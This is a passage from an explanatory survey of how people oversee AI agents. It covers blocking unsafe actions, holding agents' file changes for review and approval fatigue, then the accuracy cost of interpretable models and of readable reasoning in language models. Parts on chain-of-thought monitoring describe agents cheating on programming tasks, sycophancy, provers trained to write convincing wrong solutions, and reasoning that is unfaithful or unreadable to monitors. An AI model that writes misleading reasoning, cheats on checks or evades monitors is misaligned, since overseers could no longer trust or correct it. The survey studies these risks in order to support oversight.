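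Hossain and colleagues also used their recording software to block actions automatically. In tests with two small language models, each facing 120 attacks, blocking reduced the number of unsafe actions agents carried out from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. With each model, agents completed four fewer of the 120 legitimate tasks. But when the software's record of events was incomplete, blocking everything uncertain reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%.

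Screening also doesn't guarantee that people examine the remaining requests more carefully. In Yan's experiment, screening cut the requests from 18 to 10, seven of which were for actions the user hadn't asked for. Participants approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that saw every request. In the simulated chemical plant, by contrast, people took a stricter alarm more seriously. Yan's requests described each action neutrally, so they may not have felt like alarms.

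#### Holding changes for review

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. The agent can work without interruption, inspect the effect of each command and undo its mistakes. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the harmful changes appeared to fit the task, but the user could still reject them at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and needed less input from the user.

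The user then has to judge a list of changes, which is easier than judging a list of commands because the changes show what happened. But she can still miss errors, as people did when checking Magentic-UI's finished work. The method also works only while the effects stay inside the system, so it can't undo the leak of a password, for example. The invoice company could queue the agent's payments until five o'clock, which would give the manager an afternoon to cancel payment 27, but after that the company would be no better off than without the queue.

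### Do fewer requests sideline the overseer?

Developers have a case for making agents ask for approval less often. A request that users approve without reading slows the agent down and protects nobody, and it may teach them to approve the next one the same way. Some users turn the requests off. If an agent asks rarely, users might pay attention when it matters. Anthropic sees oversight as being able to intervene when necessary, which doesn't require a decision on every step.

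Mitchell and colleagues think the trouble goes deeper than the number of requests. They argue that current agents wear down the abilities that oversight requires:

1. To catch an agent's mistake, people need to know the work well, pay attention and understand what the agent has been doing.
2. They keep these abilities by using them, and an agent takes over the work in which they would do so.
3. The more capable the agent, the less practice they get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.
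4. Current designs make matters worse because they present the agent's activity in whatever form suits the agent, and leave the user to make sense of it while also trying to get a job done.

They also warn of a feedback loop, because developers train models on people's reactions, and inattentive overseers may react in ways that reinforce the problem. They propose deliberate points of friction and displays that help people regain their understanding of the situation. They also want employers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue, and preserve their skills in the underlying work.

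Much of the evidence in this position paper comes from developers' self-reports or from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. This evidence makes the decline plausible, but to show that agents cause it, researchers would have to follow overseers for months and test whether they get worse at finding errors. Participants in Yan's simulated day spent only about two minutes making decisions, which is too short to show such a change.

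People who see fewer requests may still oversee the agent. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and half said they set limits beforehand. But 40.2% said they let it run with little monitoring, and 31.8% said they pay less attention once an agent has proved reliable, which is roughly what Mitchell and colleagues fear.

The two sides disagree less about approval requests than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues list repeated approval prompts as a cause of inattention, so they have no reason to defend all 321 requests. A company could drop the routine ones and still make the request about supplier 27 harder to approve, for example by requiring the manager to enter the name of the person who confirmed the account by phone.

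Removing requests does nothing for her skills, but keeping them wouldn't help much either, because clicking "approve" 321 times a day is not practice in recognising fraud. If the company wants her to be able to judge payment 27 after a year with the agent, she probably has to keep processing some invoices herself, which uses up part of the time the company bought the agent to save.

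## How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

A company that wants its finance manager to judge an agent's decisions can improve the requests and reports she reads. It can also restrict the agent to decision methods she can follow, such as the short list of rules for holding or paying invoices. The agent may then make more mistakes. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued for at least 25 years about how many more, partly because they define "interpretable model" in different ways.

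### Defining the accuracy cost

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the models a company would consider, and $\mathcal{H}_I$ the ones its staff can follow. Write $R(h)$ for the probability that model $h$ gets a new case wrong. The accuracy cost of insisting on an interpretable model is

$$C = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_I} R(h) \;-\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)$$

If the best model of any kind would misjudge 4% of invoices and the best rule list would misjudge 5%, requiring a rule list lowers accuracy by one percentage point. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) also treats interpretability as a restriction on the available models, and notes that a trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

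The accuracy cost can't be negative, because the company can choose an interpretable model even when it isn't required to. If a rule list made fewer mistakes than every other model, the cost would be zero. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) derive this and related results in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* without defining interpretability. They assume only that someone can sort models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones without looking at the training data, so the results apply to rule lists, short equations and anything else people might find readable.

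No company gets to use the best possible model, though. It has a limited number of past invoices and picks the model that makes the fewest mistakes on them, which may not be the one that will do best on new invoices. The extra mistakes are called estimation error. If $e_I$ is the estimation error with the restriction and $e$ the estimation error without it, the company will observe

$$\text{gap} = C + (e_I - e)$$

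A flexible model often has the larger estimation error, because it can fit coincidences, such as three past frauds that all arrived on a Tuesday. Suppose that with 500 past invoices, the estimation error is 4 points for the trained model and 1 point for the rule list, and that both shrink with the square root of the number of invoices:

| Past invoices | Error of trained model | Error of rule list | Gap |
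|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4% + 4% = 8% | 5% + 1% = 6% | −2 points |
| 5,000 | 4% + 1.3% = 5.3% | 5% + 0.3% = 5.3% | About 0 |
| 50,000 | 4% + 0.4% = 4.4% | 5% + 0.1% = 5.1% | +0.7 points |

The rule list is one point less accurate in every row, but a company with 500 invoices would still do better with it, and one with 5,000 would notice no difference.

The square root comes from a standard upper limit on estimation error, which is proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$ for $m$ past cases. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the models could label in every possible way. Rules of the form "hold every invoice above a certain amount" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single invoice either label but can't hold a small invoice and pay a larger one.

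Simple models lose this advantage when a flexible model can get almost every case right. Dziugaite and colleagues explain that the limit may then be proportional to $d/m$, which shrinks much faster. Ignoring constants, flexible models with $d = 10{,}000$ and $m = 4{,}000{,}000$ cases would have a limit of 0.0025. Simple models with $d = 100$ that can't fit the cases as well would have a limit of $\sqrt{100/4{,}000{,}000} = 0.005$, twice as high.

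### Breiman's forests and Hoadley's scorecard

The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known argument that interpretability reduces accuracy. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he urged his colleagues to make more use of methods that predict well, even when the resulting model doesn't describe how the data arose. He thought accuracy and simplicity were in conflict, and called this the Occam dilemma.

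His main evidence compared a single decision tree with a random forest, which lets 50 or 100 trees vote on each case. A reader can follow one tree from question to question, so Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. The table shows five of his ten comparisons:

| Task | Error of single tree | Error of forest | Difference |
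|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% | 10.9 points |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% | 9.0 points |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% | 8.4 points |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% | 3.0 points |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% | 1.1 points |

On the diabetes task, a hospital would gain very little accuracy by replacing a readable tree with a less interpretable model. On the digits task, the single tree makes nearly three times as many mistakes as the less interpretable model. Breiman recommended aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

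Bruce Hoadley disagreed in a comment published with Breiman's paper. He worked for Fair, Isaac, a credit-scoring company whose customers insisted on models they could understand. Its scorecards add up the points a borrower gets for each characteristic, such as how often she was more than two months behind on her payments.

Hoadley had built a scorecard from 36 candidate characteristics and found that every version that used 27 to 36 of them did equally well on new data. He kept the version with 27, which he called the Fat Scorecard. It slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built from the same data. He then tried adjusting the scorecard for particular groups of borrowers, but none of the adjustments helped.

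In his reply, Breiman called the company's method an exception. He added that accuracy comes first in credit rating and stock prediction, and that interpretability can be "finessed". His example was a money manager who chose stocks with neural networks but showed clients decision trees fitted to the networks' output, because this kept the clients happy. Those trees were post-hoc explanations, so they may have misdescribed the networks used to invest the clients' money.

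Hoadley's case shows that the accuracy gap can disappear on a real commercial problem, but he didn't claim that the method would work on every data set. The case also contains some evidence for Breiman's view, because the more readable of two scorecards gave up some accuracy. A typical scorecard had about 15 characteristics. The Fat Scorecard, with 162 separate point values, was harder to read than a thinner one but beat it on four sets of test data, including data from one, two and three years later.

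### Why many good models might include a simple one

Hoadley's equally good scorecards are an example of what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting points and found 32 different solutions with about the same error. The Rashomon set contains all the models under consideration whose error is within a small margin of the lowest, and the Rashomon ratio is the share of the models under consideration that belong to this set.

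Breiman thought the effect made it risky to draw conclusions about the world from any single model. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, thinks it also undermines his claim that accurate models have to be complicated. If many different models are about equally good, she argues, a simple one is probably among them. Laid out in steps, her argument is:

1. In many problems the outcome is partly random. Two borrowers may have identical records, yet only one repays.
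2. This noise makes complicated models do worse on new data, so analysts who test their models switch to a simpler class.
3. Within the simpler class, a larger share of the models do about as well as the best one.
4. Simple functions can closely approximate more complicated ones, so a large set of good models will usually contain some that are simpler still.
5. With modern computers, people can find them.

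#### Noise

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* how noise can lead to simpler models. They also prove that for ridge regression, a common way of fitting linear models, adding random noise to the input features increases the Rashomon ratio.

A short calculation shows one way in which noise makes models look alike. Suppose each outcome has probability $q$ of being the opposite of what the facts suggest, and a model disagrees with the ideal rule on a share $\delta$ of cases. Its error rate is

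$$q + \delta(1 - 2q)$$

If the labels have no noise, a model that disagrees with the ideal rule on 10% of cases has an error rate 10 percentage points higher than the rule's. If noise flips each label with probability $q$ = 40%, the gap is only 2 points, so many more models fall within a small margin of the best.

If borrowers really are this unpredictable, the bank loses little accuracy by using the simpler model. But if the noise comes from clerks who recorded the wrong outcomes, the simpler model is still 10 points worse at predicting what really happens, even though it scores only 2 points worse on the records.

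#### Approximation

The fourth step needs more than a large Rashomon set, because the good models in it could all be complicated. Breiman's 32 solutions, for example, were all neural networks. Rudin acknowledges that the simpler class must be able to represent the more complicated one well enough. An analyst can't assume that on a new problem.

Rudin's evidence comes largely from practice. She worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from messy records, some with information about cables dating back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. Power engineers could understand the simple model and pointed out problems with the data, and correcting those problems made the predictions more accurate. An interpretable model can therefore end up more accurate because it helps people improve the data,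 an effect that the formula for the gap leaves out.

#### Finding the simple model

Breiman used a method called CART, which builds a tree one question at a time and never checks whether a different set of questions would make a better tree overall. A good tree may therefore exist even when CART gives a poor result. Rudin says that current methods can find small, accurate trees within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets, which wasn't possible when Breiman and his colleagues published CART in 1984.

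Some interpretable rules are hard to find even in principle. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule made of three alternatives, such as "hold the invoice if A and B, or if C and D, or if E and F". Computer scientists have shown that if a widely believed conjecture is true, no fast method can always learn such a rule in this short form. But each such rule is equivalent to a long list of conditions that must all hold, and learning the list is easy. With 30 yes/no features, the method has to consider 216,000 possible conditions. Because the two forms are equivalent, using the short rule would lose no accuracy, but a company may only be able to find the long list, which nobody can read.

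#### Two ideas of simplicity

Breiman and Rudin also have different models in mind. Breiman's simple models were mostly linear regressions and CART trees. Rudin includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as a carefully optimised tree or a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. In a linear model, an offender's predicted risk of committing another crime must change at the same rate with every year of age. In an additive model, it can fall and then level off, which Rudin considers more realistic. Because she allows more models, the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable one can't be greater under her definition than under Breiman's, and may be much smaller.

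For tabular data with noisy outcomes, the later evidence supports Rudin. Breiman's comparisons show how much accuracy his simple models gave up, but other interpretable models may give up less. Rudin's argument is a good reason for a company to look for an accurate simple model, though one may not exist.

### Images and language

Rudin's argument doesn't apply to recognising images or processing language, because these tasks have little noise to make different models perform alike. If a photograph contains a chair, for example, "chair" is always the right label. Rudin notes that extremely complicated neural networks dominate both fields. Flexible models can get nearly every case right in these fields, so they can have the faster-shrinking estimation error that Dziugaite and colleagues describe.

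Breiman's results only partly fit this pattern. The tree did much worse than the forest on digits and letters, where the right answer is usually clear, and nearly as well on diabetes, where it isn't. But the gap was also large for identifying types of glass, even though the forest got 22% of the samples wrong.

The Rashomon argument gives no reason to expect interpretable models to be nearly as accurate as other models on images and text, because its premise fails there, but they still might be. (Language models that reason in readable text raise separate questions.) Some tables also have little noise, and a low-noise problem can have a simple solution if somebody has recorded the right features. For example, whether invoice 31 bills twice for the same delivery is a matter of fact, but a short rule comparing supplier, delivery date and goods might catch nearly all such duplicates.

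### A provable cost in clustering

For most problems, nobody can calculate exactly how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up, because nobody knows the best possible model. Clustering is an exception. It sorts cases into $k$ groups without labels, so that each case is close to the centre of its group. The k-medians method minimises the total distance to the centres, and k-means minimises the total squared distance.

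The groups can have complicated boundaries. To make the groups easier to explain, a designer can require a threshold tree, in which every question compares one feature with one number and each group has a single leaf. With two groups, the tree has only one question.

Suppose the company scores six suppliers as high (1), average (0) or low (−1) on the size, frequency and lateness of their invoices. Three suppliers are high on two measures and average on the third, and each is average on a different measure. The other three follow the same pattern, with low scores in place of high ones. The natural groups are the high suppliers and the low suppliers, with centres at $(1,1,1)$ and $(-1,-1,-1)$. If distance is the sum of the differences in the three scores, each supplier is one unit from its centre. The total distance is 6, and no other split into two groups gives a lower total.

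If we split the suppliers with one question, such as "Are its invoices larger than average?", two of the high suppliers get a yes, but the third has average-sized invoices and ends up with the low suppliers. Even with the best centres for these groups, the total distance is 10. Every other single question also gives 10, because the six suppliers are arranged symmetrically. Using a tree therefore increases the total distance by 67%, and more data or faster computers wouldn't reduce that increase. With squared distances, the total rises from 4 to 7.5, or 88%.

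With more features, the k-medians total in examples of this kind gets closer and closer to twice the unrestricted one. Gupta, Pittu, Svensson and Yuan proved in 2023 that for any number of groups, the best tree costs at most

$$1 + \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k-1}\right)$$

times as much as the best unrestricted clustering. The limit is 2 for two groups, about 3.8 for ten and about 6.2 for a hundred. They also constructed data for which the ratio is nearly the natural logarithm of $k$, so nobody can improve the limit by much. For k-means, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to $k$. Their upper limit grows only slightly faster, as $k \log\log k$.

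These are worst cases, and a tree may lose very little on ordinary data. How much it loses also depends on the size limit. If the company allows three questions instead of one, it can ask whether a supplier's invoices are larger than average, then whether they are smaller than average, and, if neither, whether they are more frequent than average. This recovers the natural groups, and the total distance is 6 again.

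### Measurements on tables of data

The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model depends on the best such model, so a study that tests a poor one can overestimate the loss. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 real data sets, using nine methods to predict numbers and seven to sort cases into two classes. The comparison involved training models more than 700,000 times.

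Two methods were consistently good at predicting numbers: the Explainable Boosting Machine, a kind of generalized additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. For classification, the best method varied from one data set to the next, and measurable properties of the data were little help in predicting which method would be best. An invoice check is a classification task, so a company that tried only one interpretable method could easily blame interpretability for poor accuracy that came from choosing the wrong method.

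That comparison includes only interpretable methods, so it doesn't measure the accuracy gap between them and a black box. The "interpretability tax" it reports is in training time, which was much longer for methods that search for especially compact models.

#### Predictions made from past cases

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, measured the accuracy gap between an interpretable model and a black box more directly. They started with TabICL, a neural network that takes in a table of labelled cases and predicts the labels of new ones. They replaced its opaque last stage so that each prediction of their version, KernelICL, is a weighted average of the labels of past cases. For an invoice, the company could see how much each earlier invoice counted toward the prediction.

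A prediction that draws on thousands of past cases isn't very readable, so the researchers also measured how widely the weights were spread. Their measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of past cases that a prediction depends on. If five cases count equally and the rest not at all, the perplexity is 5. The table gives it as a share of all past cases, averaged over 55 data sets:

| Version | Share of past cases used | Accuracy |
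|---|---|---|
| TabICL, averaging 32 variations | Opaque | 83.33% |
| Control with an opaque last stage, trained like KernelICL | Opaque | 82.91% |
| KernelICL, closer cases count more | 28.63% | 82.87% |
| KernelICL, nearest cases only, number tuned for accuracy | 11.89% | 82.79% |
| KernelICL, five nearest cases | 0.28% | 81.28% |

The tuned version loses only 0.12 points compared with the control. But for a company with 10,000 past invoices, 11.89% is about 1,200, too many for a manager to look through to check one payment. She could look at five, but the version with five loses 1.6 points.

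Even then, she can't follow the whole procedure. A large neural network still determines which past invoices count as near, so she would see that five earlier invoices led to a hold but not why they counted as near. Ordinary nearest-neighbour prediction calculates nearness directly from the recorded features, which a person can check. It was about 5 points less accurate than KernelICL at a comparable number of neighbours, so KernelICL's advantage came from the opaque part of the system.

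Miftachov and colleagues found that the neighbours KernelICL chose in a set of diabetes records were more alike in glucose and body mass index, two of the main risk factors, than ordinary neighbours were. The network's measure of similarity therefore looks sensible in this case, but someone would have to repeat the check for each new use.

### Where the cost fell for donated kidneys

A few cases can account for most of an average gap. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) worked out where the gap arose in decisions about donated kidneys. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States are not transplanted. Organisations normally offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and it deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept it. They can save time by offering it out of sequence, but patients higher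 on the list then miss their turn.

The researchers trained models to predict whether someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They set the penalty for keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence at 1, and for needlessly taking a kidney out of sequence at 0.5. If the probability of early acceptance is $p$, the expected penalty is $1 - p$ for keeping the kidney in sequence and $0.5p$ for taking it out. These are equal at $p = 2/3$, so the kidney should stay in sequence if $p$ is higher.

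The system first applied two readable models, a CART tree and a set of 80 rules extracted from a random forest. Each model gave a range for $p$ and recommended an action only if the whole range was on one side of two-thirds. If both models recommended the same action, or only one made a recommendation, the system followed it. If the recommendations conflicted or there were none, the system used XGBoost, a black-box method that combines many small trees, to decide about the kidney. In practice, a person could review these kidneys instead.

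On 21,574 kidneys held out for testing, the rules resolved 93.5% of cases. The combined system was 80.2% accurate, compared with 81.5% for XGBoost alone, and its average decision cost was 9.1% higher.

| Who decided | Share of kidneys | Average cost with XGBoost alone | Average cost with the combined system | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readable models agreed | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.114 | 4.8% |
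| Only the tree made a recommendation | 7.8% | 0.224 | 0.287 | 28.0% |
| Only the forest rules made a recommendation | 6.4% | 0.222 | 0.267 | 20.0% |
| XGBoost, because the rules gave no clear answer | 6.5% | 0.202 | 0.202 | None |

About two-thirds of the lost accuracy came from the 14.2% of kidneys for which only one of the two readable models made a recommendation. These were hard for XGBoost too, which got about a third of them wrong. Many were of middling quality. The two readable models agreed on about 94% of the best and worst kidneys.

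The increase is slightly larger, about 10%, for the decisions the rules made, because the overall figure includes the kidneys left to XGBoost. The breakdown also suggests a compromise, which is to use the rules only when both models agree. The increase would then fall from 9.1% to about 3%, but a black box or a person would have to decide on about 21% of kidneys instead of 6.5%.

Of 2,738 usable kidneys that had gone to waste, the combined system would have flagged 1,920 for allocation out of sequence and XGBoost 2,079. Flagging a kidney doesn't guarantee a transplant, but the difference of 159 kidneys could matter to patients, and it shows the loss more concretely than a percentage point of accuracy does.

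Pollack and colleagues say it is well known that interpretability reduces accuracy, whereas Rudin would expect little or no loss with data this noisy. The Pollack results don't settle the disagreement, because the 9.1% gap is between one specific black box and two specific readable models. One of the readable models was a CART tree, the method Rudin criticises, and the researchers didn't test an optimised tree or a generalized additive model. A better readable model might have reduced the gap.

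Models also score well in this comparison by predicting what people did in the past, which may not have been right. Because the rules were readable, the researchers could have an AI agent compare 113 of them with the medical literature, and it proposed reversing eight. One of these takes certain good-quality kidneys out of sequence when the donor's blood is high in creatinine, a sign of kidney injury, although recent studies suggest that such kidneys can do well. If those studies are right, a model without this rule would make better decisions but be less accurate on the old records. The audit was a proof of concept, and the researchers say that its findings need a fuller clinical review.

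### How the measure of interpretability changes the answer

The accuracy loss depends on which models a company counts as readable. Every list of up to 5 rules is also a list of up to 50 rules, so tightening the limit can only increase the loss or leave it unchanged. Measuring the loss at several limits, as Miftachov and colleagues did, is therefore more informative than giving a single figure.

Researchers usually set the limit by size, such as the number of rules or the depth of a tree, because size is easy to count. But Billa and colleagues point out that nobody has an objective way to compare interpretability across different kinds of model. A tree with ten leaves and a formula with ten terms are about the same size, but a manager may find one much easier to apply than the other. She would also have to allow for overlap among the kidney rules, since one kidney in the study matched a branch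 of the tree and four of the forest rules.

Size also doesn't measure whether readers understand the features. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that rejects a loan because the applicant's income is below 40,000 and her "character" is too low. The explanation is short, but it doesn't help her if she doesn't know what the bank means by character. The researchers asked people to rate how well they understood each feature in two data sets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one about signs of smoking. They picked the ten features most useful for prediction, then kept the five that people understood best. They report that accuracy stayed high and that the explanations looked more understandable, but they had not yet tested them on users.

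By this measure, the same model can be interpretable for one reader and not for another. A transplant surgeon knows what glomerulosclerosis is, but many patients don't. A hospital that wants patients to understand its kidney rules might have to drop the biopsy results or translate them into plain language. Dropping them could make the predictions less accurate, while translating them wouldn't change any decision.

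How large the loss looks also depends on the units. The kidney system's accuracy fell by just over one percentage point, which meant 7% more mistakes, or 9.1% more when some mistakes are counted twice as heavily as others. For the invoice company, losing one point of accuracy could mean four more wrong account codes in every 400 invoices, which would take four minutes to correct, or four more payments to fraudsters.

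## Readable reasoning in language models and what it costs

A large language model contains billions of numbers, so nobody can follow its calculations the way a person can follow a list of rules. But many current models write out reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. A model writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece becomes part of its input for the next, so it can use the chain of thought as scratch paper, as a person does in long division.

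Before paying invoice 27, the agent might write, "The email gives a new account. The sender's name matches the supplier, so the change is probably genuine." A manager who read this would see that the agent had trusted the sender's name, which she couldn't learn from an action trace that recorded only what the agent did.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect useful evidence in a model's chain of thought. Training favours chains of thought that help the model reach a good answer, and OpenAI doesn't penalise a model for what it writes there. But models could learn to write less, or to write things people can't follow. Preventing this may reduce accuracy or require more computing power.

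### Readable, faithful and monitorable

A chain of thought is readable if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. It is monitorable if it lets someone predict the behaviour they are worried about. In the table, the worry is that the agent will change a supplier's bank details without confirmation:

| What the agent writes before it makes the change | Readable | Faithful | Monitorable |
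|---|---|---|---|
| "The supplier phoned to confirm its new account", which the agent made up after deciding to trust the email | Yes | No | No |
| A private shorthand that determines the decision but that nobody can decode | No | Yes | No |
| Gibberish that has no effect on the decision but appears only before unconfirmed changes | No | No | Yes |

The gibberish example is contrived, but it shows that a monitor can predict behaviour from text it doesn't understand. The manager couldn't rely on such a pattern for long, because it might disappear when the developer updates the model.

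The monitor can be a person but is usually another AI model, so monitorability depends on the reader as well as the text. Researchers often measure it with a score called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which tracks monitorability during training, defines the score as

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor recognises, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80% of unconfirmed changes and clears 90% of honest payments scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

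### Training a model to write solutions people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured an early example of the accuracy cost. They trained a large model, the prover, to solve school maths problems in a way that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. In the main experiment the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size. Each round of training had five steps:

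1. The researchers train the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and, in later rounds, from the provers of earlier rounds as well.
2. They give the prover a problem and tell it, at random, to be "helpful" or "sneaky".
3. They reward a helpful prover for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
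4. They stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions convince the verifier as well as the helpful prover's correct ones do.
5. They add the new solutions to the verifier's examples and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

The reward prioritizes convincing the verifier over correctness. If a helpful solution scores 0.6 above the average for its problem, the prover earns 0.6 if the solution is correct and loses 0.6 if it is wrong. For a sneaky solution, the signs are reversed. The prover loses 1 for any solution that scores below average, whether or not it is correct. When the researchers tried prioritizing correctness instead, training went less well.

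To find out whether people could check the solutions too, the researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each one:

| How the researchers trained the prover | Correct answers | How well people could check its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, with light training on maths text | Fewest | Well |
| For correct answers only | Most | Poorly, and worse as training went on |
| Against the verifier | In between | About as well as the starting model's |

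Kirchner and colleagues call the difference in correct answers between the last two rows the legibility tax. They plot it instead of giving a single percentage. The prover's accuracy improved over successive rounds, so the tax shrank, but it didn't disappear.

The prover trained only for correct answers began to solve each problem in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text that still ended in the right answer. People had the most trouble with its solutions to problems it couldn't reliably solve, the ones that most need checking.

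The results depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training became unstable, and the prover was weak and its solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but still hard for people to check. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases.

#### Separating the reasoning from the proof

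Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning has to be readable. They required the prover's working to be readable, but a developer could instead let a model reason without that requirement and train a second model to turn the result into a clear proof. This might reduce accuracy only slightly or not at all.

This works well in maths because a valid proof establishes the answer however the model found it. With payments, though, a second model could write a tidy argument for paying invoice 27 that cites a matching purchase order and a plausible amount. The manager could confirm both facts without learning that a fraudster's email had determined where the money would go. The second model's argument would be a post-hoc explanation, so someone would still have to monitor the original reasoning.

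The method also needs problems with known answers. The experiment used only one set of fairly easy maths problems, so it doesn't establish how much accuracy an agent that handles invoices would lose if its reasoning were made readable.

### A smaller model that reasons for longer

OpenAI's December 2025 study measured monitorability with 13 evaluations covering 24 different settings. They use three designs:

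- Intervention: researchers change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change affected the answer.
- Process: experts list the few ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome: researchers measure something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task, and the monitor has to predict it.

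In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final answers. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Monitors did badly on one test of sycophancy, meaning that a model changes its behaviour to please the user.

OpenAI also trained a family of models whose training compute differed by a factor of up to about 100. A larger model does more calculation for each word it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be about as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and easier to monitor.

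OpenAI calls the drawback of switching from a large model to a small one a "monitorability tax." The small model needs more computing per run to match the large one's capability. If the developer would otherwise have used that extra computing to let the large model reason for longer, switching lowers capability by an amount that OpenAI describes as small and shows in a graph.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the large model uses 10 units of computing per word and writes 500 words about an invoice, for a total of 5,000 units. The small model uses 1 unit per word but needs 8,000 words, so it uses 60% more computing and produces 16 times as much text. At 240 words a minute, the finance manager would need 33 minutes to read the small model's reasoning for one invoice, and two minutes to read the large model's. The extra text helps only if software screens it and sends her the few cases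 that matter.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them didn't fit the trend, so the exact trade-off is uncertain. The capability tests covered maths, science and programming, the same subjects used in training, so a small model might lose more on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also didn't count the time people spend waiting for a longer answer.

A cheaper option is to ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used a hint, and monitor the reasoning it writes before replying. This improved monitoring, and a company pays for it only when a case needs a closer look. Monitoring was less effective when it covered only the reply, so a manager who asks the invoice agent whether it did anything risky should have software examine its new reasoning as well as its answer.

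### Simplifying the model's calculations

Reading a chain of thought means relying on what the model writes. Another approach is to make the model's calculations simple enough to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training models in which most weights are zero. A weight is a number that controls how strongly one part of the network affects another, so a weight of zero means no connection. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

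The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The connected parts that remain are called a circuit. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

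The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One part detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another records whether it was single or double. A later part finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The model could still do the task when the researchers disabled everything except the circuit, but it did much worse when they disabled only the circuit. These results are much stronger evidence of faithfulness than a model's own written account.

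Another circuit detects whether one list is nested inside another, which affects how many brackets the model has to close. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Understanding the circuit let the researchers predict an error in new cases, which is the test of cognitive sufficiency.

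#### The cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. If cost rises in proportion, the sparse equivalent of a model that cost £1 million to train would cost between £100 million and £1 billion. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore get a much less capable model. This is the loss of accuracy that comes from restricting the choice of models, though here it is easier to measure in computing than in wrong answers.

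Making a model sparser, so that fewer of its weights are non-zero, makes it less capable but easier to interpret if the total number of weights stays fixed. Adding more weights while keeping the number of non-zero ones fixed improves both capability and interpretability. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ordinary ones.

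Interpreting circuits also takes people's time. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. Nobody has found a nine-connection circuit for deciding whether a supplier's email is genuine, and there may not be one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

Researchers have suggested training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. Their first experiments changed an ordinary model's output in the expected direction on two simple tasks. A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be interpreted one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. This makes sparse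 models easier to study but doesn't reduce the compute they need.

### Testing whether the written reasoning is faithful

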